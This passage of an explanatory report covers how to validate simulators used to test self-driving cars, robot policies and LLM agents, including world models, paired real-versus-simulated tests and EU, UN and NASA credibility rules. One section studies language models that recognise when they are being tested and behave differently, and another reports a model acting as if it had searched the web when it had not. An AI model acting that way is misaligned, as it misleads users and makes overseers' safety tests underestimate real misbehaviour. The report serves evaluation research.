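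The model under test is then a policy, the network that chooses the actions of the car or robot. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop for robots. The test starts from a real picture. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the pictures that would follow, and the policy chooses its next action based on those. At the end, a person or another model judges from the video whether the policy completed the task.

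Learned simulators are attractive mainly because they save labor. Ma and colleagues cite one robot policy whose evaluation took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs. With a world model, engineers also don't have to build every object by hand, which is difficult for cloth and liquids.

Every generated picture becomes an input to the next prediction, so small errors can grow. In 40-second runs, Ma and colleagues found that general-purpose video models often began plausibly, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects turned into other objects. A world model can also generate different futures from the same start and actions, so a single run may miss a failure. *StressDream* (2026) reports that ordinary generation often misses failures, and it steers the world model towards failures that a tester describes in words. Like the violations AutoFuzz finds, failures found this way do not give a failure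 rate.

### No specification and few examples

A world model's training goal, to predict the recordings, is the closest thing it has to a specification. That goal does not specify how far a braking car should travel, and no line of code calculates the distance. Engineers can still verify the software around the network by checking that commands arrive in the right units, that the left and right cameras have not been swapped, and that the same random seed gives the same video.

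They can also test the network on cases with an obvious answer. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave 11 video world models pairs of nearly identical scenes that should end differently. In one pair, seven models let a ball drop through a pipe in both scenes, and only two got both endings right. Among the simulated scenes, the highest average for any task was 13.3%. The models did better on the easiest task with real scenes, where eight of the 11 correctly put a small cup inside another cup and left a large one resting on top. The scenes contain balls, cups, boxes and dominoes, so the scores do not transfer directly to a world model trained for driving, but the method does. It needs no specification beyond everyday physics.

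Validation is hardest for actions that are rare in the recordings. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 moments in which a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, and the driver braked in 9,990 of them. If the policy being tested fails to brake, the world model has only ten examples of what happens next. It may generate the usual ending anyway, with the car slowing down or the pedestrian stepping back, so that the policy wrongly passes the test. The simulator is therefore least reliable for the mistakes the test is meant to find. The team also has only ten real cases to compare it with, and cannot safely stage more.

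The simulator's network learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a. Its estimates are reliable only for pairs of o and a that the recorded drivers produced. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) call this limitation the action-coverage gap in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*.

A sharp, confident prediction does not show that such a pair was in the data. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, point out that a scene and an action may each be familiar when their combination is not. Their method trains the network to report its doubt about each step,

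u = W/(W + S),

where S is the amount of evidence for that step and W is a fixed weight, here 2. With S = 198 the doubt is 1%, and with S = 2 it is 50%. A widely used world model called DreamerV3 in effect assumes S = 198 for every step, including steps unlike anything in its training. The method multiplies trust along a run. A step with 5% doubt keeps about 96% of the trust that came before it, so 20 such steps leave about 44%.

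In one experiment, this measure of uncertainty raised an alarm before all 20 falls of a simulated agent, while the usual measure, the spread of the predicted outcomes, raised none. Twenty falls are a small test, and the measure is itself learned, so it also needs checking. But such warnings would help a tester identify which verdicts to discard.

### The five-level scheme

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should pass, in order, before its results count as evidence of safety.

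| Level | What the developer may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | Nothing about the policy; the video only looks plausible | Measures of visual quality and smoothness over time |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Tests of whether the video follows the commanded action |
| L2, envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid under stated conditions and for runs up to a stated length | The range of the training data, a limit on drift, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
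| L3, failure-attributable | The tester can tell whether a failure near or beyond those limits came from the simulator or the policy | Known signs of unfamiliar inputs, and a procedure for attributing failures |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, success in simulation predicts success in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

L2 corresponds to what NASA calls the domain of validation, except that the limits come from the training data and are harder to locate. L4 requires paired tests, but its evidence seems too weak as stated, because simulated and real failure rates can correlate perfectly even when the real rates are much higher, as with the five detectors earlier. A team that wants to rely on individual passes should also measure the false clearance risk.

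Oefinger and colleagues have not yet tested whether the levels in their proposed scheme are sufficient or in the right order. They note that general methods for L2 do not exist and that real failure data for L3 are scarce. A team can run the same policy in a generative world model and on a real robot and compare the results, as several teams have done. Oefinger and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the gap between such a model and reality immeasurable because nobody has a recording of a future that did not happen.

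### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Each generated video started from one of 400 real driving clips and a command for one of eight manoeuvres, such as a left curve. A separate network then inferred from the video which manoeuvre the car had performed and what path it had taken. They measured visual quality with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID, and with a variant that is more sensitive to faults in motion.

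| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Motion-sensitive variant (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest run with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked better, but Epona's followed the commands better. Both models scored well above the 12.5% expected from random manoeuvres, so both pass L1 as Oefinger and colleagues define it, although Vista showed the wrong manoeuvre two times out of three. The run lengths are very short for testing. A car braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² on a wet road takes five seconds to stop, longer than either model stayed within 1.8 m of the commanded path.

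One reversal shows that good visual quality does not guarantee that a world model follows actions, but not how often the two diverge, since two unrelated rankings of two models would disagree half the time. The cause is also unclear because Vista and Epona differ in design, training data and size. The comparison was slightly uneven too, as the Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark and Oefinger and colleagues generated the Epona videos themselves.

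L1 and the run lengths compare the generated path with the commanded one, not the videos with reality. A real car on ice would also depart from the commanded path, so a world model that followed every command perfectly would do well on these measures but simulate ice incorrectly.

Ma and colleagues found a much closer link between appearance and usefulness. They collected videos from world models that over 100 teams had entered in a public competition, and had people score how well each video matched a real robot run. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with these scores. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, which gave two points for the right outcome and one for a good-looking video. The entries probably also varied more in quality than Vista and Epona, and a world model that produces incoherent images is unlikely to predict the outcome correctly.

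Some visual measures were misleading even there. Background stability correlated at −0.45 with the scores, because a world model that ignores every action and returns a still picture has a perfectly stable background.

### Agreement with real robots

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports one of the larger comparisons. The team fine-tuned the video model Veo on robot recordings to predict the views of four cameras from a planned sequence of robot positions. In the simulator, eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the resulting eight-second videos. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

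The team also edited the starting pictures to create situations absent from the policy's training. In both the simulator and the real world, the best policy's performance fell least with extra toys on the table, more with a coloured cloth, and most with an unfamiliar object to pick up. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.86, but over only a few conditions. In other edited scenes, the policy closed a laptop with scissors lying on it and touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The team reproduced both behaviours with real props. This supports using the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour, but not to rule it out. The simulator was known to handle contact with small objects poorly, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

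Later studies report higher correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between simulated and real success rates for six policies, with 90 sessions per policy. With only six policies, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to nearly 1. The test was also open-loop, because the world model received the whole action sequence in advance.

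*ProWorld* (2026) closed the loop and reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. So a good result for one world model is no evidence about the next. The line that best fits ProWorld's results is

simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5,

in percentage points. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time in reality would score about 19% in simulation, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 84%. The ranking survives, but the worst policies look better than they are.

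Other world models err in the same direction. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they were on the robot, though it had only five real runs for each policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) suggests a cause, since its baseline world model showed the robot completing tasks after failing to grasp the object, but the study compared its videos with a conventional simulator, not with real robots. Training data may be partly responsible, since demonstrations mostly show success and adding recordings of failures reduced ProWorld's overestimates.

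A policy may also fail differently in a world model than on a real robot, even when its success rates match. An engineer who wants to repair the policy needs to know how and at what stage it fails more than how often it succeeds. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models with a real robot that swept up trash and collected clothes. Which world model was most accurate depended on the task and on what the study measured, such as the type of failure or the stage at which it occurred.

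The oracle may also be a learned model. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that GPT-4o, used as the judge, sometimes gave high scores to videos in which nothing on the table had moved. A team can catch this by having the judge score real recordings with known outcomes, as *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) did with 48 of them, and by including some in which the robot does nothing.

### Language models that play tools

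A software agent is a language model that can call tools, for instance to search files or send email. Building a working copy of every tool is slow, so testers often use a second language model to simulate the tools. This model writes a plausible reply to each new call, based on the tool's description and the earlier calls. The agent acts on the reply, and a judge reads the record at the end.

Suppose an agent is told to delete old drafts from a simulated mailbox and also deletes signed contracts. Before counting this as a failure, someone who knows the real mail program should check whether it could have put contracts in the drafts folder, whether it would have asked for confirmation, and whether the deletion could be undone. If the simulated tool produced output that the real one never would, the failure may be a false alarm. They should also read some of the passing runs, because a simulated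 tool that always reports success will hide failures.

A third language model used for these checks may make the same mistakes as the one that simulated the tool. *EnvSimBench* (2026) avoids this by comparing each simulated step with an answer computed by a program. *MCP-Persona* (2026) replaces the language model with simulated tools written as code, and compares their replies with those of the real tools. It first gives both the same starting data, because a simulated tool that lacks a user's record will return an error even if its logic is correct. Its simpler baseline simulation returned generic error messages instead of the service's specific codes, which could change what an agent does next.

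Testers can also inject faults by rule. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; listed by ICML as *When Simulation Lies*) applied 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 tool-use tasks and tested 21 models. Each disturbance was based on a documented problem, usually one described in a bug report about real agent software.

| Disturbance | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typing errors and rewording | under 5 points |
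| Duplicate or similar tools | 10 to 20 points |
| Misleading tool names and descriptions | about 40 points |
| A timeout or other error on the first call | about 30 points |

Larger models were not reliably more robust. The bug reports show that these problems occur but not how often, and the benchmark injected an error into every first call, so the measured drops do not predict failure rates in real use. The models tested were also fairly small or, like OpenAI's o4-mini, no longer current.

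The oracle for injected errors is also debatable, because it gives credit only if the agent calls the correct tool again. That rule is sensible after a timeout, but after a refused login it may be better to tell the user. In 47% of one model's failures after an error, the agent replied without making a new call, and some of those replies may have been reasonable.

### Language models that play users

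Simulated users tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that they were excessively cooperative and rarely frustrated or vague, which raised agents' success rates above those with real people. More capable language models did not reliably simulate users more faithfully. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users also ask more questions and are more polite than people with the same task.

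This bias may leave a ranking intact. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users on a benchmark of 12 systems. When a leading language model played the user, every score rose but the order of the systems barely changed, so checking only the rankings would have missed the problem. The paper's own simulated user reveals personal information in stages, depending on how the system behaves, and its results had a correlation of 0.993 with the published ranking. This correlation measures agreement with an existing benchmark, which itself still needs to be compared with people.

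Learned simulators can also produce incorrect rankings. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three published sets of checks detected the bias.

### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reduced the need for simulated users by starting from real conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders examined the new model's real conversations, so the team could compare each forecast with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million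 conversations.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests built from difficult prompts. Over 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the method's accuracy, because some misbehaviours are far more common than others and even a rough forecast will rank them correctly. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

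The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate its replies in its own real conversations. Because the users' requests were unchanged, any difference from the original replies had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its faults no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

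The environment of an agent that uses many tools is harder to simulate, because a tool's reply may depend on files that have since changed. Using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had a language model simulate the tools' replies. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original record, a copy of the code from that date, past tool replies and read-only network access. This shows that one language model could not tell the two apart, but it does not prove that an agent would behave the same in both.

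The method also misses rare events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model can detect signs that it is being tested. Its training text includes examinations, benchmarks and discussions of AI safety tests, so it may behave differently in an artificial situation than it would with a real request. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations it takes to be tests and in 2% of all others. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its misbehaviour rate is about 0.12% in testing and 1.9% in real use. The test would underestimate the real rate by a factor of 16, even if every simulated tool and user were accurate.

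Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised that it was being tested. When asked directly, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The signs were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In alignment tests, which look for deception and similar behaviour, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In simulated deployment, every measured rate was within 2.6 times the rate for real conversations.

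The first measure shows what the model can detect when asked, not what it notices during a test. The second misses any recognition that the model does not write down. Neither shows how much recognition affects behaviour, although graders judged that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. A team could estimate the effect by running the same tasks with and without the telltale signs and comparing the results.

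### Keeping the test away from real systems

Connecting the agent to live services would make a test more realistic, but Williams and colleagues reject this for unreleased models because the agent could leak data or damage something during the test. Checking whether the agent can reach a real system is part of verification. The specification can list every address and account the environment may use, and any other connection is a fault, even if the simulated tools closely imitate real ones.

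A wrong network setting may not show up in the verdicts, so engineers need to check the isolation separately. They can send a harmless request from inside the environment to an outside server they own and confirm that it fails. They should also confirm that the environment contains no working passwords, that "read-only" connections reject a change to a dummy record, and that a log outside the agent's control records every attempted connection. They need to repeat these checks whenever somebody changes the environment.

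## What simulated test results can support in a safety argument

A safety argument, or safety case, explains why a system is safe enough for a stated use and gives evidence for each claim. Simulated tests can contribute individual failures, which engineers investigate and repair, and statistics such as a failure rate. A failure can be worth repairing even if nobody knows how often it would occur, but a failure rate is of little use unless the team knows how it chose the scenarios and how simulated results compare with real ones.

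### From a fuzzing failure to a decision

Suppose a guided fuzzer reports that a simulated car hit a pedestrian in fog. The car was travelling at 10 m/s when she stepped out 15 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 8 m/s², it could have stopped in 3 + 6.25 = 9.25 m. But the detector lost her for 0.7 s, so the car travelled another 7 m before braking and hit her at about 4.5 m/s.

The team first tries to reproduce the collision with the same scenario, random seed and software versions, then repeats the scenario with other random seeds. If seven runs out of ten end in a collision, the first collision was not the result of one unusual seed. The team can then simplify the scenario by removing the fuzzer's additions one at a time. If the collision still happens without the parked van and the second pedestrian, but stops when the fog is removed, the team has far fewer possible causes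 to examine.

The team should next rule out a fault in the simulator. The stopping distance shows that the collision was avoidable. If the car stops in time when the planner receives the pedestrian's true position, the problem is in the detector or the images it received. The team should inspect the images from the missing 0.7 s, because a rendering bug may have erased the pedestrian. The earlier checks on the time step and the collision detector also apply. If the simulator is at fault, the team should fix it and rerun all earlier tests, including those that passed, because the same bug may have hidden real failures.

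The team should check whether the simulated failure could happen on a real road. At the fog density in the scenario, b = 0.03 per metre, about 5% of the light from an object 100 m away reaches the camera. Fog this thick does occur on roads. If the company does not allow the car to drive in such fog, the same scenario can test whether the car recognises the fog and stops driving. The team should also vary the settings around the failure, because a collision that needs a walking speed between 1.31 and 1.32 m/s is less urgent than one that happens at any speed from 1 to 2 m/s.

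A replay on a test track, with a dummy and real fog, would be the best evidence, but the team may wait months for the fog. A simpler test is to park the car 15 m from the dummy on a foggy morning and check whether the detector keeps registering it. This is safe but tests only the detector. A few clean runs are a poor reason to dismiss the failure, since a car that fails 30% of the time would pass three runs in a row about a third of the time. If the failure cannot be replayed safely and could hurt someone, it seems right to treat it as real until there is evidence against it.

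The team might retrain the detector on foggy images, or have the planner keep a pedestrian's last position for a second after the detector loses her. The second repair would also help when something other than fog hides her, but it could make the car brake for people who have already left the road. The team should therefore retest the original scenario, similar scenarios that it left out of the retraining, and ordinary driving in clear weather. It should also run the fuzzer again, because the repaired system may fail in new ways.

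### A campaign with no failures

Suppose the repaired car then completes 50,000 fuzzed scenarios without a failure. This shows that one fuzzer, with its particular seeds, alterations and oracle, found no failures in the time it had. It does not put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the scenarios are not a random sample from any defined population. The team can learn more by planting faults and counting how many the fuzzer finds in the same time. If it finds 18 of 20, the failure-free run is decent evidence that few similar faults remain, but if it finds only three, the run is very weak evidence of that.

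Random scenarios do give an upper limit on the simulated failure rate. If 10,000 scenarios drawn independently from the operating conditions all pass, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%, by the same calculation that gave 299 runs for a one-in-a-hundred failure.

That limit applies only to failures in simulation. In the earlier invented set of 200 paired tests, 2.5% of scenarios failed both in simulation and in reality, and another 2.5% failed only in reality. If the team fixed every failure that the simulator could reveal and changed nothing else, the simulated failure rate would fall to zero, but the real rate would fall only from 5% to 2.5%. Running more simulations would not reveal the remaining failures.

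### Failure share and failure rate

When a fuzzer does find failures, it is tempting to divide them by the number of runs and call the result a failure rate. An invented example shows how far off this can be:

| Condition | Share of real driving | Share of fuzzed runs | Failures within the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Light fog | 2.9% | 30% | 2% |
| Dense fog | 0.1% | 60% | 30% |

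The car fails in 18.6% of the fuzzed runs, but it would fail in only about 0.19% of scenarios over the mix of conditions in real driving. The fuzzed rate is higher because the fuzzer mostly tests conditions where the car is weakest, as it is designed to do.

In principle, the team can recover the failure rate by weighting each run:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢfᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed. p(xᵢ) is the probability of run i's scenario in operation, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the generator produces it. A dense-fog run has a weight of 0.1/60, or about 0.0017, and a clear-weather run has a weight of 9.7. This method, called importance sampling, works well when a team designs the generator for it and records the generator's probabilities.

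With a guided fuzzer, q is usually unknown because each input depends on the results of earlier ones. Weighting by broad condition does not solve this, because the fuzzer also searches for the worst cases within dense fog. The 30% failure rate it finds there is therefore not the failure rate in ordinary dense fog.

Often p is uncertain too. If dense fog makes up 1% of driving instead of 0.1%, the overall failure rate in the example rises to about 0.45%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that used importance sampling to estimate the safety of a self-driving system, and warns that the real distribution of environments is difficult to model, which can bias the resulting guarantees.

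Large weights also make the estimate unstable. In 1,000 fuzzed runs, only 100 would be in clear weather. Most likely none of those would fail, and the estimate would be about 0.09%. A single clear-weather failure would raise it to about 1.06%.

Weighting can't correct for a condition the fuzzer never generates. Suppose 1% of driving is in snow, where the car fails half the time. Snow would add half a percentage point to the overall failure rate, more than all the conditions in the table combined, but a fuzzer without a snow setting produces no snowy runs to weight. Teams are better off using the fuzzer to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate how common failures are.

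### Correcting simulated results with paired tests

A random sample of simulated scenarios still gives the wrong rate if the simulator is inaccurate, but a smaller set of paired tests can correct it:

estimate = simulated failure rate + average paired difference.

The paired difference is the real result minus the simulated one, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. It is 1 for a false clearance, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the two results agree.

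Suppose 2% of 10,000 random simulated scenarios fail. The 200 paired tests had five false clearances and one false alarm, so the average difference is (5 − 1)/200, or 2 percentage points. The corrected failure rate is 2% + 2% = 4%.

The 200 real tests alone gave a failure rate of 5%. The estimates differ because those 200 scenarios were slightly harder than average. In simulation, 3% of them failed, compared with 2% of the large sample. The correction adjusts for this difference, which would not be possible using only the real tests.

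The standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate, also falls. The variance of the paired differences is 6/200 − 0.02² = 0.0296, and the variance of the simulated results is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The standard error of the corrected rate is therefore

√(0.0296/200 + 0.0196/10,000) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. For the 200 real tests alone it is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or 1.5 points. It would take about 317 real tests to reach 1.2 points without the simulator.

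Almost all of the remaining error comes from the pairs, so running a million simulations would barely reduce it. A bad simulator can make the estimate worse. If the system had failed 3% of the paired scenarios in simulation, and those failures were unrelated to the real results, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, and the team would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulator.

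The method depends on how the team chose its scenarios:

- Both the large simulated sample and the paired tests must come independently from the same distribution, and that distribution must match the operating conditions.
- The team must choose the pairs at random, not because they look difficult or have already failed in simulation.
- The model under test, the simulator and the oracle must stay the same throughout.

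Failures from a guided fuzzer do not belong in either sample. Missing verdicts from real tests are also a problem, especially if the runs that go wrong are the most likely to lose their data.

Badithela and colleagues tested this kind of correction, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. In each analysis, they combined 60 paired evaluations with hundreds or thousands of additional simulated ones. They scored partial success from 0 to 1, so their results are average scores rather than failure rates.

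| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to put a tomato on a plate | 0.72 | over 25% |
| More general policy, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| More general policy, three easier positions | about −0.05 | none |

The saving is measured against the number of real trials that would give an equally narrow 90% confidence interval. For the first policy, the interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, a useful but modest improvement. The last row shows that the simulator reflected the difference between the hard starting position and the easy ones, but did not help predict the small differences that remained when Badithela and colleagues left the hard position out.

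Badithela and colleagues also tuned the simulated lighting to make the policy perform as well as possible. This could make the simulator too optimistic, but the paired tests can correct that bias. A bigger concern is that most of the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. The team removed objects with no real counterpart, such as plates, but the guarantee still assumes that both sets represent the same distribution. The measured savings are credible, but the confidence intervals for the real robot depend on that assumption.

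Neither version of the method can establish the very low failure rates that people expect of cars. Even if all 200 paired tests had agreed, the rate of false clearances could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. The correction suits questions such as whether a robot drops 4% or 8% of its objects. A failure that occurs once in a million scenarios will almost certainly not appear in 200 pairs.

### What regulators and standards require

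*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets binding rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use virtual tests as evidence if they show that the simulation is credible. The credibility assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurate and correct it is, what training its users need, and whether it suits the driving system and its operating conditions. The outcome defines the range within which the manufacturer may use the simulator.

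For verification, the manufacturer has to document tests of the code and estimates of numerical error. It must also explore the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour, and may use coverage measures to show that it has done so. A fuzzer is well suited to that search. A sensitivity analysis then identifies the settings that affect the results most.

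For validation, the manufacturer compares simulated and real measurements, such as detection rates, positions and braking times. It chooses how large a gap is acceptable and has to justify that choice for the purpose of the test. If the results remain uncertain, it has to add safety margins. Random simulations must be exactly repeatable, and the manufacturer has to keep every simulator version that produced data for certification. It documents all of this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests.

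The regulation does not set a numerical limit on the gap or require a measured false clearance risk. This leaves room for very different simulators, but it depends heavily on the authority's ability to challenge the manufacturer's choice. The regulation also requires the validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs "in the same manner" outside the scope of the validation, which seems impossible to meet in full. For example, a comparison in daytime fog cannot ensure that the simulator handles headlight glare at night equally well.

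These credibility rules are still in force in late 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation in March and added requirements for automated valet parking. It is a step toward approving such cars in unlimited numbers. The earlier scheme allowed only 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) provides technical guidance on the credibility assessment.

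The new UN regulation for driverless systems cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that a UN vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June. The United Nations sent the draft to member countries on 30 July, and it becomes law only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). The United Nations text of a separate regulation for driver assistance systems, where a person remains responsible for the car, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

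Under the new rules, virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). How to show that they do will depend partly on guidance that was still in draft in 2026. The summary of the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lists a framework for simulation credibility among the document's subjects. According to records published with it, the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed pass/fail tests.

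An authority can run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of this part of the draft, would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within the simulator's scope and capability. That would save money, but a test on the manufacturer's own simulator would repeat any error in it. Some of the tests should be physical, and the authority should choose those without telling the manufacturer in advance.

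NASA's standard is more explicit about what to do with results from outside the domain of validation, though it is not a law for cars. It applies to simulations that support critical decisions in NASA projects, and project managers can adapt its requirements with approval. It requires verification and validation, and a record of the conditions that each has covered. Anyone who uses the simulator outside those conditions or its permitted uses must attach a warning to the results, stating which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what likely consequences. This rule would suit fuzzing well, because a fuzzer can easily generate tests outside the validated range. A failure there may still deserve investigation, but the team would know not to count it as validated evidence.

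The standard does not set a minimum level of credibility. Each project has to record its own acceptance criteria and report the credibility levels it reached, and the decision-makers judge whether those levels are good enough. The latest edition of NASA's handbook adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models. ISO has guidelines for assessing whole virtual test environments for automated driving, but they don't cover the validation of individual sensor and vehicle models, so a team would need to validate those separately.

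### When to repeat the checks

NASA requires teams to renew their records when the simulator or the real system changes. The European Commission requires documentation with each release of the simulator, although manufacturers can carry over results from earlier assessments. Carrying results over is reasonable if a change cannot affect them, so the team has to work out which checks each change could affect.

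| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Simulated camera or lighting | Sensor checks, then paired tests of the detector's output |
| Simulated tyres, brakes or solver | Tests with known answers, then braking tests on a track |
| Model under test | Simulated tests and a random sample of paired tests |
| Oracle | Scoring of stored real and simulated runs |
| Fuzzer | Checks of its alterations and of whether its inputs stay in the validated range |
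| Operating conditions, such as a first winter | Paired tests in the new conditions |

A change in the model under test is easy to overlook when the simulator stays the same. But a retrained detector may rely on shadows that the old one did not use and that the simulator renders poorly. The earlier paired tests would not reveal this because they used the old detector.

A small sample can reveal only a large change. If a team repeats 30 pairs after an update and every verdict agrees, it can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of verdicts disagree. That may be enough after a minor update to a warehouse robot. For a new detector in a car, the team would want more pairs, concentrated on the conditions where people could be hurt. It should analyse those pairs separately, because they are not a random sample of all driving.

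### Objections about cost and missing data

Engineers object, with reason, that this takes too long. A team that can run ten paired tests a day needs 30 working days for 299 pairs. If it wants a separate bound for each of five weather conditions, it needs 150 days. A company that updates its software every month cannot finish this testing for every release.

Badithela and colleagues describe similar difficulties in robotics. Real trials are hard to run in parallel, and someone often has to record the result and reset the scene by hand. Most studies therefore report only 20 to 40 real trials per policy, which is often too few to tell two policies apart. Setting up a physics simulator also takes time, particularly matching its appearance and motion to reality.

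The European Commission's rules let an assessor exempt simulation tools that have little influence on safety from the full assessment, and let a manufacturer validate the models of the camera, brakes and surroundings separately. Separate tests are cheaper, but they can miss problems that appear only when the models run together. For example, a camera model may be accurate in fog and a brake model accurate on a wet road, but the complete simulation may still pass each picture to the detector a tenth of a second too early.

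Missing data is the harder objection because more money does not always solve it. Badithela and colleagues wanted thousands of real objects with matching digital models, but no such collection existed. They also note that, even when real tests are possible, repeated trials from the same starting position can end differently. Other real tests are too dangerous to run.

In such cases the team has to make a smaller claim. It can report that the simulator exposed a fault and that the repair removed it in simulation, without giving a real-world failure rate. It can also restrict the first release to conditions in which it has been able to compare simulated and real-world results, such as low speeds in daylight.

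Data collected after release can fill some of the gaps. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers have to report serious incidents without delay and show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-release assessment. A team could recreate each incident in its simulator and check whether the simulated car fails too. If it doesn't, the team has found a false clearance, though someone may already have been hurt.
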